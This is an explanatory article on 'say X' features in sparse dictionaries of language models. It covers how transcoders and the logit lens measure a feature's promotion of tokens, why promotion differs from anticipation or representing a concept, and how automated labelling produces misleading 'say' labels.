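# "Say X" features in sparse dictionaries of language models, and what they show about concepts

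## What sparse dictionaries are and what "say X" means

Large language models produce text one small piece at a time, and mechanistic interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a model to work out how it arrives at each piece. One of their main tools is the sparse dictionary, which describes the model's internal activity in terms of many separate units, called features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Researchers then give the features short labels, or use other language models to do so. Some labels name something in the text so far, such as "Texas". Others begin with "say", such as "say Austin", "say 8" and "say a capital". A feature gets a "say X" label when it seems to make the model more likely to write X next.

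A reader of introductory accounts might also take "say Austin" to be the place where the model keeps its idea of Austin. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes features as concepts that a model might use in its internal reasoning. Whether the feature is that place depends on what the label claims, which in turn depends on how a model turns activity into words and how a dictionary gets its features.

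### From tokens to logits

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters. It converts each token of the prompt into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one token position to another, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes the information at each position using simple units called neurons (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*).

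Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, so the vector at any position is a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the step at layer $i$ as

$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

where $r$ is the residual stream, $a$ the output of attention and $m$ the output of the MLP. After the last layer, the model takes the residual stream at the last token and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one direction for every token in the vocabulary. Out come the logits, one score per candidate token, and a final function converts these scores into probabilities. Course notes from the Bau Lab draw out the useful consequence: because the residual stream is a sum, the logits are a sum too (setting aside a rescaling step), with one contribution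 from each component of the model. So it makes sense to ask how much a single component added to the logit of "Austin", and "say X" labels depend on being able to ask that.

### Why researchers do not simply read the neurons

Neurons are the obvious components to study, but they are often hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic. The usual explanation, superposition, is that a model represents more things than it has neurons by giving each thing its own combination of neurons. This works because most of those things are absent from most texts, so the combinations seldom interfere with each other.

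Since 2023, it has become less clear how hard neurons are to interpret. Arora and colleagues accounted for nearly all of a model's subject-verb agreement with about 200 neurons, a circuit as sparse as the ones they built from learned features. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 openly available dictionaries and found that, in late layers, features closely matching a single neuron typically produced over half of all feature activations. At their strongest activations, the neurons were about as easy to interpret as the features, but over a broader range of activations they mixed topics again. "Say X" features are common in late layers, so a fair number of them may be near copies of neurons. A neuron labeled "say Austin" would still have to pass the same tests as a feature with that label.

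### Encoder, decoder and loss

The simplest sparse dictionary is the sparse autoencoder. It takes a vector of model activity $x$ and tries to rebuild that same vector from a few features. In the version of Bricken and colleagues,

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x-b_d)+b_e\big)_i, \qquad \hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$. Row $i$ of the matrix $W_e$ is the feature's encoder. The more of that direction there is in $x$, the higher the activation. ReLU turns negative values into zero, which means the feature is inactive. The vector $d_i$ is the feature's decoder, the direction it adds to the rebuilt vector when it is active. The $b$ terms are constant offsets. There are normally many more features than neurons. For example, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 features on the activations of 512 neurons.

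Training adjusts these numbers so as to keep a two-part loss small:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x)$$

The squared difference measures how badly the dictionary rebuilds the activity. The sum penalizes activation, which pushes most features to zero on any given input, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. The loss doesn't refer to meaning or to the next token. Bricken and colleagues count leaving out the model's output as an advantage, because training then ignores what a feature does to the model's later behaviour, and that behaviour can serve as a separate check on how people interpret the feature.

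A transcoder has the same kind of encoder and decoder but a different target. It reads the input of an MLP and rebuilds the MLP's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it by

$$z(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}x+b_{enc}), \qquad TC(x) = W_{dec}\,z(x)+b_{dec}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{TC}(x) = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x)-TC(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda_1\lVert z(x)\rVert_1$$

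where the last term is again the summed activation of all features. A sparse autoencoder describes the activity at one point, whereas a transcoder stands in for a step of computation. This makes it possible to calculate how strongly one feature directly feeds a later one at the same token: take the earlier feature's activation on the current text and multiply it by the dot product of its decoder with the later feature's encoder. The activation changes from text to text. The dot product does not.

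The cross-layer transcoder extends the decoder. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, let each feature read the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU works like ReLU, except that the activation has to clear a threshold before it counts. The loss again has two parts, summed over layers:

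$$\sum_{\ell}\lVert\hat{y}^{\ell}-y^{\ell}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\rVert\,a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

where $y^{\ell}$ is the true MLP output, $W_{dec,i}^{\ell}$ collects all the decoders of feature $i$, and $c$ is a constant. The function tanh levels off, so a feature that is already strongly active costs hardly anything extra when it becomes more so. The penalty therefore comes close to counting active features. The largest dictionary of Ameisen and colleagues has 30 million features and covers Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the company Anthropic. On average 235 features are active per token, and the normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%, so a good part of what the MLPs do falls outside any feature. "Sparse dictionary" is the general name for all these designs, much as in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026).

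### Output features and the acronym that ends in DAG

Ameisen and colleagues draw an attribution graph to see which features mattered for one output. Its nodes are the features active on a single prompt, the tokens of the prompt, the candidate output tokens, and error nodes for whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct. An edge from node $s$ to node $t$ has the weight $A_{s\to t} = a_s w_{s\to t}$, the activation of the source times the strength of its connection to the target. The method holds the attention patterns fixed at their values on that prompt so that these effects add up. As a result, the graph can show what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes, so researchers merge features that play a similar role on the prompt into a supernode.

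Ameisen and colleagues find two sorts of feature easy to label. Input features, common in early layers, are active on specific tokens or groups of closely related tokens. Output features, which are common in late layers and get the "say X" labels, "promote continuing the response with specific tokens or categories of closely-related tokens". An input feature's label describes when it is active, while a "say X" label describes what the feature does once active and doesn't specify when that happens. Features in the middle layers tend to be more abstract, and labelling them requires considering together the texts they are active on, the tokens they promote and the features they connect to. It may be impossible to label some features in terms of tokens. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that a feature can have a precise job in steering attention without corresponding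 to a recognisable token on either the input or the output side.

*Circuit Tracing* works through an example with an invented organisation. Given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", an 18-layer research model continues with "DAG". The attribution graph has three main paths, which start from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Three features are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. They form one supernode because only the word's first letter matters here. The features for each word feed later features for saying its first letter in the right position, and an underscore in a feature's name stands for any letter. "Analytics", for instance, feeds "say _A" and, together with "Digital", "say DA_". These "say" features feed "say DAG", which raises the logit of the final token. Features for being inside an acronym, and inside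 one that starts with N, also raise that logit. "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it works mainly through attention patterns, which the graph leaves out.

They tested this account by reversing the sign of a supernode's activation and observing how the other supernodes changed. Suppressing the features for a word weakened the features for its first letter, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA_".

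"Say DAG" is a good label, but this evidence is not enough to credit the model with a concept of DAG. The group does not exist, and the token is actually a lower-case "dag", because the model's vocabulary marks capitals with a separate token. Lindsey and colleagues found "say Austin" features when Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas. That label has the same form and rests on the same kind of evidence, but because Austin is a real city, readers are much more likely to conclude that the model has a concept of it.

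### Three claims under one label

Calling a feature "say X" could mean at least three things. The promotion claim is that the feature, when active, makes token X more likely. The anticipation claim is that the feature is active when, and only when, X is about to be said. The concept claim is that the feature represents what X means, whatever the wording and whether or not X is said next. For example, a feature for the concept of Austin would be active on a text about the capital of Texas that never names the city, and in the middle of a sentence about Austin whose next word is "has".

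None of these follows from another. A feature could raise the logit of X a little in thousands of contexts where the model ends up writing something else, so it would promote X without anticipating it. It could also be active before every X without raising X's logit, if it only accompanies the features that do. And a feature for the meaning of X should often be active when X is not coming at all. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, make part of this distinction by assigning "say X" features and semantic features to separate roles, so the same graph can contain both "Texas" and "Say (Texas)". They also warn that a peak of activity on one prompt is ambiguous. An attribution graph covers one prompt, so it may support the claim that a feature promotes X there, but it cannot establish that the feature is active when, and only when,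 X is coming.

A feature can raise the logit of a word even when the anticipation and concept claims are false of it. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve, as a true "say 'during'" feature would be. They found only features that were active on some of the prompts. Even if one of these features raises the logit of "during", the anticipation claim is false of it, because it is inactive on at least one prompt where the model is about to write the word. The concept claim is false of it too. A feature that carried the meaning of "during", roughly that one thing happens within the time of another, should be active across the ordinary uses of the word, and on "in the course of" as well, but each of these features is inactive on some of twelve plain uses. The model may still have the concept and represent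 it elsewhere, at an earlier token or across several features, but the labelled feature doesn't show that it does.

For even smaller words, such as "of" and "in", it is hard to say what the concept would be. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) has a language model sort features into supernodes and instructs it to leave "say 'of'" and "say 'in'" out of every group, on the grounds that they describe a syntactic role, not a semantic concept. This is a rule for keeping graphs readable, not a finding, but it treats features that promote a word without representing a concept as common.

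Arithmetic is a cleaner case, because one can check a feature on every two-digit sum. Ameisen and colleagues describe a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku for additions in which one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. It raises the logits of numbers ending in 5. They at first thought it covered any sum ending in 5, because of what followed it in sample texts, but separate features cover other such sums, like 7 + 8.

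Bricken and colleagues hold that a useful dictionary must let us explain both when a feature is active and what effects it has downstream, and that the two explanations should agree. A "say X" label describes the effects. To support the claim that the feature also represents a concept, we need to check when it is active. It should stay active when the wording changes but the meaning does not, and it should be inactive when the same token is coming for an unrelated reason.

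## How a feature raises the probability of a token

An active feature directly affects the logit of every token. Anyone with access to the model's weights can calculate this effect from the feature's decoder and the unembedding matrix, which checks part of the claim that the feature promotes a particular token without running any prompts. The rest of the feature's effect passes through later layers and is harder to measure.

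### The direct push on a logit

Take a feature that is active at the last token of the prompt, with activation $a$ and decoder $d$. Let $u_t$ be the unembedding vector of token $t$. The feature's own contribution to the logit of $t$ is

$$\Delta z_t = \frac{a\,(d\cdot u_t)}{\sigma}$$

The dot product $d\cdot u_t$ (also called the inner product) is large when the two vectors point in similar directions. The number $\sigma$ stands for the final normalisation, the step that rescales the residual stream just before the unembedding, and $u_t$ includes any learned weights of that step. A feature of a cross-layer transcoder has one decoder for each layer it writes to, so the decoders are summed first:

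$$\Delta z_t = \frac{a}{\sigma}\Big(\sum_{\ell} d^{\,\ell}\Big)\cdot u_t$$

Only $a$ and $\sigma$ depend on the prompt, and both rescale the contributions to all tokens equally. The ranking of tokens therefore stays the same, so if "Austin" is first in a feature's list on one prompt, it is first on every prompt where the feature is active. So it makes sense to give a feature one promotion label for all prompts, at least for its direct effect.

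The normalisation complicates the calculation, because $\sigma$ depends on everything in the residual stream and not just on the feature in question. Ameisen and colleagues hold $\sigma$ at its value on the prompt, which keeps the result in units of logits. A common shortcut is to normalise the decoder by itself, which gives a usable ranking of tokens but not the size of the feature's effect on a given prompt. In many models, including the 18-layer one that Ameisen and colleagues studied, the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so a vector written early makes up a shrinking share of the total unless later layers write it again. When they do, per-layer dictionaries have features with the same role in many layers, whereas a single cross-layer feature can cover them all.

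### From logits to probabilities

The model's last function, softmax, turns logits into probabilities by $p_t = e^{z_t}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. If a feature adds $\Delta$ to the logit of one token and leaves the others alone, that token's probability goes from $p$ to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\Delta}}{1-p+p\,e^{\Delta}}$$

In other words, the odds of the token are multiplied by $e^{\Delta}$. For a push of +2 that factor is about 7.4, whatever the starting point, but what it does to the probability depends heavily on the starting point:

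| Probability before | Probability after a push of +2 |
| --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 0.07% |
| 1% | 7% |
| 10% | 45% |
| 40% | 83% |
| 90% | 98.5% |

Suppose that on one prompt "Austin" has a probability of 40% and a rival token has 55%. The push raises "Austin" to 83% and lowers the rival to 15%, so a model that always picks the most likely token changes its answer. On another prompt, "Austin" starts at 1% and the rival at 60%. The same push moves them to 7% and 56%, so the output stays the same. Someone who looked only at the output text would conclude that the feature controls the answer on the first prompt and does nothing on the second.

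A push of 2 to a token's logit is realistic. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* reports that switching off one token-promoting feature changed the logit of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer. Those figures come from prompts on which each feature was especially active, so a typical push is probably smaller.

The calculation above also assumes that the other logits don't change, but they usually do. If two tokens each have a probability of 40% and a feature raises both logits by 2, each token's probability rises to only 48%. The effect on a token's probability depends on how much the feature raises its logit relative to the others. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, their 18-layer model completes the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65%. In the attribution graph, "say a sport" features raise the logits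 of basketball, football and other sports together. This makes sports more likely relative to other tokens, but does little to favor one sport over another. Other features, related to basketball, raise the logit of "basketball" and lower that of "football".

*Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) describes a way to break down the difference between two tokens' scores into contributions from features learned from the unembedding matrix. On the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", Qwen3.5-2B gives "bug" a score 20.37 higher than "insect", and the largest contributions come from features for software defects.

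### Effects that pass through later layers

Researchers call the direct calculation the logit lens when applied to a feature's decoder. It is accurate only if nothing between the feature and the output responds to the feature, but in practice later layers do. In the acronym example, the features for "Analytics" affect the final logit mostly through the chain of "say" features in layer 13 and beyond. Even "say _A" works largely through "say DA_". When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of "say _A", the final logit hardly changed, and they had to make the intervention five times as strong to see an effect.

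Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, write down the whole effect. Number the attention and MLP components after the feature $1$ to $n$, and let $J_k$ be the matrix that gives the change in the output of component $k$ for a small change in its input (its Jacobian). With $U^\top$ for the unembedding and the final normalisation left out, as in their derivation, the change in all the logits per unit of activation is

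$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a} = U^{\top}(I+J_n)\cdots(I+J_2)(I+J_1)\,d$$

With two later components, the product expands to $d + J_1d + J_2d + J_2J_1d$. The first term is the decoder vector passing directly to the output. The second and third are the responses of components 1 and 2 to $d$, and the last is component 2's response to component 1's response. The logit lens keeps only $d$.

Unlike the direct effect, the dropped terms depend on the prompt in more than size, because each $J_k$ depends on what else is in the residual stream. A feature can therefore have one fixed list of directly promoted tokens and still promote somewhat different tokens on different prompts once the indirect effects are in. (The word "direct" also varies between papers. Lee and colleagues count anything that passes through attention as indirect, while a direct edge in an attribution graph can include attention,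 with its pattern held fixed. A feature at an earlier token can reach the output only through attention.)

To find out how much the logit lens misses, Lee and colleagues steered 100 features from every layer of GPT-2 Small and 100 from each of four layers in three other small models. They set each feature to several strengths on 100 neutral openings, such as "Findings show that", and recorded the 25 tokens that rose most in the ranking. Then they counted how many of these were among the 25 tokens each method had predicted. They also asked GPT-5-nano to rate from 0 to 10 how well the tokens in each predicted list fit a single theme.

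| Model | Promoted tokens found by logit lens | Found by Query Lens | Theme rating, logit lens | Theme rating, Query Lens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small | 12.6% | 15.2% | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| Gemma-3-270M | 6.1% | 10.6% | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 7.8% | 9.3% | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 8.3% | 9.4% | 5.1 | 7.0 |

Including the indirect effects improves accuracy modestly. The relative improvement grows with distance from the output, as expected if the logit lens leaves out the effects of later layers. For the two larger models, the confidence intervals for Query Lens and the logit lens overlap, and even Query Lens misses about 85% or more of the tokens that steering promotes most. Some of these misses may come from Query Lens's linear approximation, which describes small changes around one reference input, whereas steering can involve large changes.

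The theme ratings improve more clearly, though a list with a clear theme can still be wrong. For one GPT-2 feature, the logit lens gives fragments such as "resil" and "soDeliveryDate", while Query Lens gives "forestry", "deforestation" and "WWF". The label "say forest" would be hard to guess from the first list.

Some other methods replace the later layers with a map fitted to a corpus. The best known is the tuned lens. *Sparse Readout Prism* warns that the choice of corpus can shape which tokens such a lens predicts. Lee and colleagues found that the tuned lens did slightly worse than the plain logit lens on all four models they tested. They suspect that a map trained on whole residual-stream vectors, with many features active at once, doesn't carry over to the decoder of a single feature.

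Attribution graphs give further evidence that indirect paths matter. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in turn and measured how much the output probabilities changed. A feature's total influence over all paths through the graph predicted this change better than its direct edge to the logit did, and the direct edge predicted it better than activation alone. The influence score doesn't distinguish positive from negative effects, so it identifies the features that matter to the output but not which of them promote the chosen token.

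It is less clear why one decoder has such different effects in different places. Lee and colleagues propose that each later layer responds to only a small part of it. In GPT-2 Small, they fitted linear maps, limited to 64 of 768 dimensions, from the features of one layer to the responses of a later one. Maps that ended at the same layer resembled each other more than maps that ended at different layers. But they compared the directions in which the responses lie, so the result seems to be evidence more about what each layer outputs than about which part of its input it responds to.

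### Input scores and output scores

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives each feature two scores, one for the tokens it is active on and one for the tokens it promotes. Both use a set $L$, the feature's top 20 tokens under the logit lens.

For the input score, they take between 20 and 100 texts on which the feature is strongly active and note the token in each where the activation peaks. If $T$ is the set of these tokens, then

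$$S_{in} = \frac{|\{t\in T : t\in L\}|}{|T|}$$

A score near 1 means that the feature is active on the same tokens its decoder points towards.

For the output score, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the feature's activation by ten times the highest activation of any feature there. They then look at the best-placed token from $L$, with rank $r$ and probability $p$, in a vocabulary of size $|V|$:

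$$P = \Big(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\Big)p, \qquad S_{out} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

Because the vocabulary is very large, the bracket is close to 1 for any token near the top, so the score is roughly the token's final probability. A high score is hard to reach. If a token starts at 0.01%, its logit must rise by about 10.6 for it to reach 80%, which is why the feature has to be amplified so much. A feature that normally determines which of several similarly likely tokens comes out on top could still score low.

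Arad and colleagues computed both scores for 100 sparse autoencoder features from the residual stream at each layer, 2,600 in Gemma-2 2B and 4,200 in Gemma-2 9B. In the first half of the layers, input scores tend to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third, the pattern reverses. In between, both scores are low. Across all layers, about 60% of features have an output score below 0.01.

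A layer-8 feature has "primary" and its variants as top tokens, with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Strong steering makes the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". So the feature signals to later layers that "primary" has just appeared, and "say primary" would be a bad label for it despite its top tokens. By contrast, a layer-22 feature for "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Moderate steering makes the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's hair, and too much makes it repeat "hair".

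A few odd features have both high input scores and high output scores. One in layer 18 has "contact" at the top of its token list and is active on that word, but steering with it produces "lenses", which is lower on the list. Its output score of 0.22 reflects a real increase in probability, but for a word that tends to follow "contact".

Both scores depend on the logit lens picking the right 20 tokens, and the results of Lee and colleagues give reason to doubt that it does, especially far from the output. A feature like the "forest" one in GPT-2 could promote a coherent set of words through later layers and still get a low output score, because the score would be based on tokens like "soDeliveryDate". The low scores in the middle layers may therefore be partly due to the wrong choice of tokens. This is less of a concern in late layers, where most "say X" features are.

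### Where the figure of one quarter comes from

How common are features that promote an identifiable token? The first version of *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, from January 2026, put the share of features that directly predict output tokens at a quarter. The count needs no prompts. It takes the logit-lens scores of every feature and applies three tests:

- The top 10 tokens must be similar in spelling.
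- The model's embeddings of those 10 tokens must be similar.
- The scores of the top 100 tokens must be concentrated on a few of them (low entropy).

A feature counts only if it passes all three. On average across layers, 24.0% of features pass in Gemma-2-2B, 25.6% in Gemma-2-9B and 20.8% in Llama-3.1-8B.

I would not lean on the exact number.

The cut-off for each test is the median value in one layer, two thirds of the way through the model, so exactly half of that layer's features pass each test. The share passing all three would be 12.5% if the tests were independent and 50% if they were interchangeable. Because the tests are moderately correlated, we would expect a share between the two. Raising the cut-offs from the 25th to the 75th percentile lowers the average share of features that pass all three tests from 50.5% to 10.0% in Gemma-2-9B and from 33.4% to 6.9% in Llama-3.1-8B.

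The pattern across layers, by contrast, barely changes with the cut-offs. In Llama the share starts near zero and climbs to over 50% in the last layer. In the Gemma models it is high in the early layers, falls in the middle and rises again. The models probably differ because Gemma uses the same vectors to read tokens in and to score them at the end, whereas Llama has two separate sets. In Gemma, a feature that recognises "primary" as the current word will also seem to promote "primary" under the logit lens. Some of the features in Gemma's quarter therefore probably recognise a token rather than predict one, and the Llama figure is a better guide to how many predict one.

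Two checks support the count. Labels from a language model that saw only each feature's top five tokens closely matched the classification (a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement), although the sample left out borderline features that passed one or two of the tests. The ablations are stronger evidence. The study paired each passing feature with a failing one from the same layer that had a decoder of about the same length and was active at the same point in the same text. In 88% to 100% of pairs, switching off the passing feature changed the logit of its top token more than switching off the failing feature did. The median change for the failing features was only about 0.02 to 0.13. These figures measure the size of the change, not its sign. In late layers, where the direct path dominates, the change is most naturally read as a drop in the logit. In early layers of Gemma, it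 is less clear whether the feature had been raising or lowering the logit.

### Promotion without anticipation or meaning

The promotion claim is well supported for late-layer features. Researchers can predict from the weights which tokens a feature should favour, and switching the feature on or off changes the probabilities of those tokens. The anticipation claim needs different evidence, because all of these methods start with a feature that is already active or that researchers have activated themselves.

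The promoted tokens also don't show when a feature is active. Lee and colleagues used a second version of Query Lens to predict which input tokens activate each feature. The predicted tokens made up only 0.6% to 2% of the tokens that the feature promoted most, though the predictions were far from perfect.

The claim that these features represent concepts has even less support. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* calls the features that pass its three tests "semantic", and this describes some of its examples well, such as one that promotes "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". But another feature that passes promotes "Ex", "EX", "exh" and "exc", which are word fragments that could begin unrelated words such as "export", "exhale" or "excuse".

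## How a feature comes to be labelled "say X"

Some "say X" labels are based on evidence other than the tokens the feature promotes. Large dictionaries have too many features for people to label by hand, so a language model usually writes the labels from a short file about each feature. The file contains the texts on which the feature was most active, and may also contain the tokens that came next in those texts and the tokens the feature promotes. These kinds of evidence can suggest different labels, and the finished label rarely shows which of them the labelling model relied on.

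### What the labelling model sees

The standard way to label a feature is to run the model over a large body of text, collect the passages where the feature is most active, and ask a language model what they have in common (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*). The resulting label describes when the feature is active. This works poorly for output features, because the word that matters comes after the one where the feature is active. For example, Neuronpedia, a website with a page for each feature of many public dictionaries, labels one feature "instances of the word 'say' and its variations". The tokens that feature promotes most are "goodbye", "hello", "aloud" and "farewell", which a reader would not expect from the label.

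EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, also gave the labelling model the tokens that a feature promotes, as identified by the logit lens. It prompted the model to pick out interesting tokens, note what the texts share, list the promoted tokens, and only then write an explanation.

In June 2025, Neuronpedia released a method designed to find "say" features. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, explains how it works, and the settings page for Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits*, as the method is called, gives the sizes:

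1. From each of the feature's strongest texts, take the 24 tokens around the peak of activation, and note the peak token.
2. Put the token that comes immediately after each peak in a separate list.
3. Add the ten tokens that the feature promotes most under the logit lens.
4. Ask a language model to find a pattern. If the tokens after the peaks share one, the answer should be "say" followed by the pattern.
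5. Keep the answer short. The prompt includes examples of good short answers and of padding to leave out, and a program cleans up the result.

The labelling model seems to pick one list and name the feature from it, instead of weighing all the evidence. Some labels on the site accidentally include the model's notes. One reads "Method used: 2 — because tokens after the peak are digits", and another starts with a 3 and refers to the top promoted tokens. Neuronpedia ran the method on layers 16 to 25 of a set of transcoders for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and uses the results as the default labels in its attribution graphs.

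### "Cities" and "say 8"

Lin gives two examples that show how much depends on the choice of list. The table adds a third feature from the same model.

| Feature | Label from activations only | Label from the 2025 method | Most promoted tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 21, no. 5943 | a mix of location names, political words, and parts of code | cities | Nairobi, London, Dublin, Sydney |
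| Layer 20, no. 14110 | bracketed citation numbers within texts | say number 8 | Efq, RenderAtEndOf, itſelf, myſelf |
| Layer 20, no. 14650 | mathematical and scientific expressions with numbers and symbols | numbers 2 and 3; say "number" | 2, 3, ipts, iedades |

On Neuronpedia's page for the first feature, the ten most promoted tokens are all city names. The labelling model generated the label "cities" from these tokens. Since this evidence is about which tokens the feature promotes, "say a city" would describe the feature better than "cities", which sounds more like a concept.

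The second feature, by contrast, got its label from the token after the peak. Lin reports that this token was "8" in every text, so the labelling model answered "say 8". (Neuronpedia's page has "say number 8".) Lin also points out that the promoted tokens have nothing to do with 8. The page lists pieces of program code and words from old printed books, such as "Majefty", a misreading of "Majesty" with a long s.

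The token after a peak comes from the text, which a person usually wrote, so the model may have predicted something else. The feature's encoder determines which texts appear in the list, while its decoder determines which tokens it promotes. If this feature's decoder were replaced with a random vector, the same 8s would still follow the same peaks in a run of the original model, and the feature would still be labelled "say 8". The label is therefore evidence that the feature anticipates an 8, but only indirect evidence that it promotes one.

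The feature may still promote 8. The logit lens leaves out the five layers after the feature, and the feature could also make 8 more likely relative to other digits without putting it in the top ten. For example, it directly lowers the logit of "3". One could test this by switching the feature off just before an 8 and checking whether 8 becomes less likely relative to the other digits.

The evidence for anticipation is also incomplete. What the list estimates is

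$$P(\text{next token is 8} \mid \text{feature is very active})$$

whereas the anticipation claim needs both of these to be close to 1:

$$P(\text{next token is 8} \mid \text{feature is active}), \qquad P(\text{feature is active} \mid \text{next token is 8})$$

The first of them is almost certainly low. The feature is active on 4.61% of tokens in Neuronpedia's sample, or about 145,000 tokens. If it were active only before an 8, at least one token in 22 would have to be an 8, which is far more than in ordinary text. About 11 of the dictionary's 16,384 features are active on a typical token, so this one is active nearly 70 times as often as the average feature. The label "say 8" may fit its strongest activations but not the great majority.

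The third feature shows that the word "say" can depend on which model writes the label. Using the same method, one language model called the feature "numbers 2 and 3", and another called it say "number", giving the digits after the peaks as its reason. The most promoted tokens on Neuronpedia's page are 2 and 3, so the first label probably came from that list. Anyone who counted "say" labels to estimate how many output features a model has would include or omit this feature depending on which model labelled it.

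### A stricter rule for "say"

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* tries to set a stricter standard for labelling a feature "say X". Its labelling model, GPT-5 mini, gets five texts on which the feature is active, the tokens the feature promotes and suppresses, and the prompt the attribution graph is about. The instructions make the texts the primary evidence and warn that the promoted tokens can be noisy. If the highlighted tokens are content words, the label should name the concept itself. If they are words like "in" or "the" that consistently lead up to the same content, the label should be "say" plus that content. In unclear cases the model should leave out "say", because "'say X' is a stronger claim and needs consistent evidence".

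Some of the resulting labels are well supported. In the graph for the capital of the state containing Dallas, one feature is active on prepositions and articles before place names and promotes "Washington", "Beijing" and "Canberra". Both kinds of evidence support its label, "say capital city". Another feature is active on the names of states and promotes forms of "governor". Its highlighted tokens are content words, so under the first rule it would be labelled as a feature for states, but the promoted tokens are so consistent that the labelling model wrote say "governor". That label seems right, which shows that the kind of word highlighted is only a rough guide.

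Labelling an uncertain case of "say Texas" as "Texas" is less cautious than it looks. Readers of a graph are likely to take a feature called "Texas" as the model's representation of Texas, which is the concept claim and needs more evidence than promotion does. "Texas" would be a weaker claim than "say Texas" if it meant only that the feature has something to do with Texas. A label such as "Texas, role unclear" would be safer.

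The labels did well on two tests. Given the evidence about a feature and ten candidate descriptions, a language model picked the right description 79.9% of the time, against 10% for guessing. Given a description and ten texts, five from the feature's strongest activations and five from other features, it chose correctly 85.4% of the time, against 50% for guessing. These tests show that the descriptions distinguish features from one another, but they are not designed to show whether "say" belongs in the label, since the model would often make the same choice with "Texas" as with "say Texas" when the alternatives are unrelated.

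The scores also depend on which model is the judge. On a similar test for whole supernodes, with GPT-5 mini as judge, the automatic groups scored 83.2% and the human-made groups 81.8%. With Claude Haiku 4.5, they scored 70.9% and 72.0%.

### How a label can go wrong

Most of the errors come from what the file leaves out. The strongest activations are the clearest cases and may not be typical. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports significantly lower label scores on randomly chosen text than on a mixture of random and top-activating text, although the learned features still beat the baselines. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues warn in *Beyond Top Activations* that crowdsourced human evaluations also typically look only at the highest-activating inputs, which makes their results unreliable.

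Listing only the next token causes another problem. If a feature prepares a word two or three tokens ahead, its list will contain "the" or a comma, and the labelling model may find no pattern. The list can look random even when the next token is easy to predict in every text. In one set of leaked notes on Neuronpedia, the peaks fall on "Importance", "Everywhere" and "Kill", from the titles *The Importance of Being Earnest*, *Everything Everywhere All at Once* and *To Kill a Mockingbird*, and the next tokens are "of", "All" and "a". The labelling model had to recognise the titles in the full texts to arrive at "famous titles and their continuation".

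Words that span several tokens make the list even harder to read. The promoted tokens of the "say capital city" feature include "berra", the end of "Canberra". A list of next tokens would contain only the beginning of such a word, which might also begin other words. Numbers have the same problem because Gemma's tokenizer splits them into single digits. The 8 in "say 8" could come from 8, 80 or 1987.

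Short labels then leave out conditions that were in the evidence. The older labels for the "say 8" feature mention citations. They may well describe the same activations, in which case "say 8 in a citation" would be better than either label alone. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give a clearer example, a feature that is active in sentences about business competition and promotes "war", as in "trade war" and "bidding war". The label "say war" would omit the business context and suggest armies.

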